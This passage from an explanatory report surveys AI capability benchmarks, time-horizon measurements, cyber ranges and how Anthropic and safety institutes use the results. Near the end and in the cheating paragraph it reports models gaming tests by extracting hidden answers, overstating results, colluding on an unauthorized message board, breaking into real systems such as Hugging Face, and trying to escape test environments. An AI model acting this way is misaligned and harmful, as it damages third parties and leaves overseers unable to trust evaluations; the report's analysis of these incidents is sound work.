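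METR then made RE-Bench part of a larger suite. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) combined it with a set of software tasks called HCAST and 66 shorter tasks, and timed human experts on them. Each model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and a curve relates its success to the length of the task:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

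Here $t$ is the time a human expert needs, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the model succeeds half the time. Suppose the horizon is 12 hours and $\beta$ is 1. The model then completes 88% of three-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 12% of 48-hour tasks, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can reliably complete 12-hour tasks.

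OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in the 2025 paper, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had expected a horizon of about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March that looked too low.

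The interval is wide because the suite was nearly saturated. Opus 4.6 succeeded at more than 80% of the tasks, leaving few failures to show where its ability ended. METR had also measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The upper bound of 66 hours does not rule out a full working week of autonomous work.

In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks to the suite. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are again estimates.

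*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the normal difference in speed between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The chart is therefore better for forecasting than for an if-then commitment, which depends on the level a model has reached.

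Cheating adds another uncertainty. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) reported that the estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how the testers counted such attempts. Breaking into the grading system takes some ability, but not the ability the task was supposed to measure.

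Anthropic's private tests of AI research became too easy at about the same time as the public ones. Opus 4.6 passed most of them, and Anthropic said they could no longer help rule out that a model had reached its threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On one task, speeding up low-level code for AI chips, the model's result depended on the scaffold, the software around the model. With the usual scaffold, it achieved a 190-fold speedup, slightly less than Anthropic expects from eight hours of expert work. With an experimental scaffold, it achieved a 427-fold speedup, well above what Anthropic expects from 40 hours.

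Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Eleven said the model was unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three said it was likely, and two said it already could. Anthropic contacted those five, found that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported the result as 0 of 16. It doesn't mention contacting the other eleven. Anthropic called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model", which seems fair.

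The staff may well have been right, because agents have done much worse on tests of open-ended research than their time horizons would suggest. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on them. The papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question.

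Epoch AI ran a similar test, in which agents had to come up with a training method that worked as well as one that human researchers had recently invented and the models had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that even with thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so the test wasn't fair for them.

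There were only three test questions in total, and agents might have done better on others. But METR found the same weakness in November, when it asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use. Its staff judged none of the evaluations good enough, although those from Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

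The simplest explanation is that benchmarks and training both favor work that a computer can check. Developers can reward a model automatically for code that runs faster, but not for choosing a research question that will turn out to matter in a year.

Research may be dangerous even when it isn't fully autonomous. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a training script with the help of either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. AI could therefore speed up AI development considerably while failing every test of open-ended research. Open Philanthropy's call excluded studies of this kind.

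### Saturation and ruling in

So far, Open Philanthropy has mostly not got the saturation-resistant benchmarks it hoped for. Making tasks longer has delayed saturation only a little. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a suite whose hardest tasks are four times as long lasts about seven months more, and experts must spend days or weeks on each new task. The tests that have best resisted saturation, such as those by Kirgis and colleagues, depend on unpublished answers and expert graders. They are small, expensive and hard to reuse, so they hardly count as benchmarks in Open Philanthropy's sense.

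High scores are now stronger evidence of danger in one area, because an agent that writes a working exploit for real software has already done something dangerous. For a complete attack on a defended network and for the automation of AI research, the real task may still be harder than the test. These are the abilities that Open Philanthropy most wanted to measure in those two fields. Righetti thought that tests could only show that an agent was not dangerous, and the tests of 2026 do this less well than those of 2024 because low scores have become too rare to rule much out.

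## How developers and AI safety institutes use the results

Governments first used the benchmarks officially in late 2024, when the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. The institutes ran Cybench and LAB-Bench alongside other tests. The developers took part voluntarily, and neither institute had the power to stop a release.

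In September 2025 the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on a range of benchmarks, including cyber tasks. Officials could see from the results which country's models were ahead, but that doesn't establish whether any of the models is dangerous.

### What Britain's institute built

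Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has adapted METR's time horizons to hacking and explains its method in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Its "narrow cyber suite" consists of self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting a weakness. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It sets the horizon at an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than METR's 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

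In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. In a year, the horizon would grow about 2.8-fold at the slower rate ($2^{12/8}$) and about 5.9-fold at the faster one ($2^{12/4.7}$).

AISI calls this an acceleration but gives no specific cause. Some of the change could be statistical, since the earlier estimate was based on even fewer models. The later estimate is fairly stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI calculates that METR's results on software tasks imply a similar figure of 4.2 months.

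Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by so much that the suite could barely measure them. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Keeping the limit so that models can still be compared is reasonable for tracking a trend, but it makes the horizon a poor guide to what an attacker who can use more tokens could do.

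AISI's two cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model attempts a whole attack, are closer to what Open Philanthropy wanted. Models get up to 100 million tokens, and AISI thinks they would probably do better with more. In one range, "The Last Ones", the model attempts a 32-step attack on a company network. The attack would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

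An earlier version of Mythos Preview had also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six successes could easily be luck. But the newer version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on the other range, "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before. The two versions share a name, so a result published for a model may not describe the version that customers get.

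On both ranges, the attacker starts with a foothold inside a network that nobody is defending. AISI says its results don't show how models would do against defended systems, and it is adding active defenses. Meanwhile, it uses the results to help the government prepare and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses and recently published advice on using AI to find vulnerabilities. These uses concern preparation for AI hacking in general rather than a decision about any one model.

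Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports that US federal agencies had until August 1, 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking leading models. Public benchmarks would be of limited help. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, using extra training and human expertise. Slater sells AI-run security testing, so he has an interest in the old tests looking inadequate, but the scores in the previous section also suggest that they are.

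Irregular, a testing lab that works with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, released a harder benchmark in June. It covers several stages of an intrusion, including reaching a restricted network. Slater still thought the field was far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

### How scores enter Anthropic's decisions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a detailed example of how a developer uses such results. The version in force since July 2026 has four thresholds, none of which concerns cyberoffense. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one automated research.

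No benchmark score triggers any of these thresholds. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped fixing its evaluations in advance and began to require an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It made the change because predefined tests might miss new risks or produce warnings too early, and because its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. Both reasons are sensible, and the tests have since saturated, which supports the second. But an if-then commitment is supposed to define the "if" in advance, and this one leaves the company to decide it later.

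Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released that September, shows how the evidence relates to the consequences. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted users get direct access to Mythos.

| Area | Anthropic's judgment | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Could help a person with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one | The same safeguards as for Fable 5 |
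| Automated AI research | Low risk, with acceleration in line with current trends | No new measure named in the summary |
| Misalignment | Low risk, no longer very low | A higher risk rating, after incidents in cyber tests |
| Cyberoffense | The strongest abilities of any model Anthropic had released | A wider safety margin in the filters that block dangerous requests |

The cyber row shows the closest thing to a decision based on benchmark scores. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did far better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests, including ExploitGym, and cited this increase in ability as its reason for filtering Fable more cautiously. The filters also block some harmless work. At the same time, Anthropic let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, so not every safeguard became stricter.

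In an earlier and bigger decision, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 companies in April 2026, officially for safety reasons. This decision is harder to trace to benchmark scores. According to The Decoder, some critics thought the restriction was overblown or a publicity move.

### When the tests run out

Once Opus 4.6 had passed most of Anthropic's tests of automated research, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was safe in this respect, and found the evidence inadequate. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

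METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By then it had results from its own tests of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a field of research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument also relied heavily on evidence that outsiders could not see, such as internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

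Live competitions are another substitute. Their challenges are new, so the answers can't be in the training data, and a model's results can be compared with those of hundreds or thousands of people. Anthropic entered Claude in seven cybersecurity contests in 2025. Claude came 297th of 10,460 teams in a contest aimed at high-school students, and solved no challenges in two of the hardest professional contests. At an invitation-only contest run by Airbnb, it was in fourth place after solving 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour, but it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

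Two of the seven contests were defensive and, unlike cyber ranges, pitted Claude against live human attackers who adapted to what it did. In one of them, the attackers went easier on Claude than on the human teams. Claude failed on one server because each login displayed an animated aquarium, which filled its memory with drawings of fish until it lost track of its task. A benchmark designer would be unlikely to anticipate that failure. But the results are of little use for today's models, because nobody can repeat the contests with a new model under the same conditions.

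Outside testers also have too few hard tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It concluded that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, based on the trend and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

By September, METR was relying even more on information from developers. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) drew mainly on information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

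### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic counts its threshold for automated research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches double its previous pace. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the pace brings two such gains, which compound to 81-fold.

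Anthropic compares the pace with the fastest it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and with the pace it would expect without that help. The threshold also requires that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling and that further acceleration seem likely. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since its February rewrite of the policy, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

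In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration was below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report. The central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

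METR published a broader investigation on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the uncertainty range is about 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized this as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, the ones agents do best.

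Five days later, in a securities filing for its stock-market launch, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on observations of current models. The day before the filing, it had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerned the pace of the whole program, while the earlier judgment concerned only Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) also thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

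Benchmark scores mattered here as a measure of how fast capabilities were improving. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's general capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Mowshowitz gives the AECI estimate of the acceleration as about 1.9 times, up from 1.7 before the latest internal models were added. The results from public models alone could still have been read as a single jump at Mythos Preview in an otherwise unchanged trend. An index can still measure progress after some of its benchmarks saturate, as long as harder ones are added, so the combined score remained useful after many of the individual scores had stopped being so.

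The benchmarks did not settle the matter, though, because an estimate of 1.9 with a wide margin of error can't show whether the pace has passed two. METR also had data on training and computing power, forecasts for future models, and interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could speed up other developers. The filing doesn't say how much acceleration Anthropic expects, or from which models. Outsiders therefore can't check the decision or tell whether it would have been different without the benchmarks.

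Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks the threshold had already been crossed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to double the pace of progress. Progress also comes from more computing power for training, so if AI doubles the overall pace through better algorithms alone, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, so researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy discoveries are made first.

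Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times, which is close to ten, although METR has good reasons to distrust such reports. A tenfold speedup is possible even though agents fail at open-ended research, if people still choose the questions and AI does nearly everything else.

Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications, so its next steps are unclear. Zinner found no separate announcement. Anthropic's policy for this threshold includes doing ambitious security research, keeping logs of all critical AI development and having AI systems search them for suspicious behavior, and testing its models' alignment in more depth. Anthropic must also get a full outside review if a risk report covers models past the threshold and has significant redactions.

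Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has a clear lead over every competitor or there is strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models have adequate safety measures. In the second case, it must match those measures before continuing. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing. Under its earlier, stricter policy, it would have halted training when a model reached a threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, about nine months before it declared this threshold met. One executive said unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic does have the plan for bad news that Soares had thought was missing, but its commitment to delay depends on its competitors.

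### Break-ins during tests

Testing dangerous abilities has caused harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been communicating on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, seemingly mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

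Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which Claude models broke into real systems during cyber tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026) reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

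These accidents complicate the demand for more realistic benchmarks. A test network that closely resembles a real one measures capabilities better, but it gives the model fewer clues that systems outside the test are off limits. Slater told Axios that models' attempts to escape their test environments already make isolated testing harder. The Hugging Face case also makes the scores less reliable, as cheating did in METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

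Incidents like these led Anthropic to raise the misalignment rating in its September system card. The company based the change on the models' behavior during the tests rather than their scores.
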